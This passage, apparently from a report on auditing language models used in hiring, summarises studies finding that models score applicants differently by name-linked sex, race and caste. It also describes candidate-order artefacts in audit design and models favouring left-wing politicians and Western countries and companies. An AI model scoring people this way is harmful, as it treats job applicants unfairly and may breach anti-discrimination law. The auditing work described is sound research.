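Results from other audits vary more. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a large experiment from 2025 found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's, a pattern that a test of race or sex alone could miss. In India, one study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect from changing the names in interview transcripts. The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites work in which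 ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of advertisements in male-dominated fields, whereas most audits report a preference for women.

Some of the measured bias may come from the test itself. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and the order of the candidates had effects about as large as the demographic effects. Suppose a model shown two identical résumés picks the first one 55 percent of the time. An auditor who always put the man first would find a ten-point gap in favour of men, even if the model ignored sex. Showing each pair in both orders removes this error.

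Names and résumés also cover only part of what a model may favour. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points on how models treat politicians, countries and companies. The models favoured left-wing politicians, Western countries and Western companies, and they penalized firms in the defence and pharmaceutical sectors. Training models to follow instructions reduced these preferences, but larger models showed them more strongly. If the preference for Western countries extended to job applicants, it could lead to a claim of national-origin discrimination under Title VII. Bias against applicants who had worked for a defence company would usually be lawful, even if they found it unfair.
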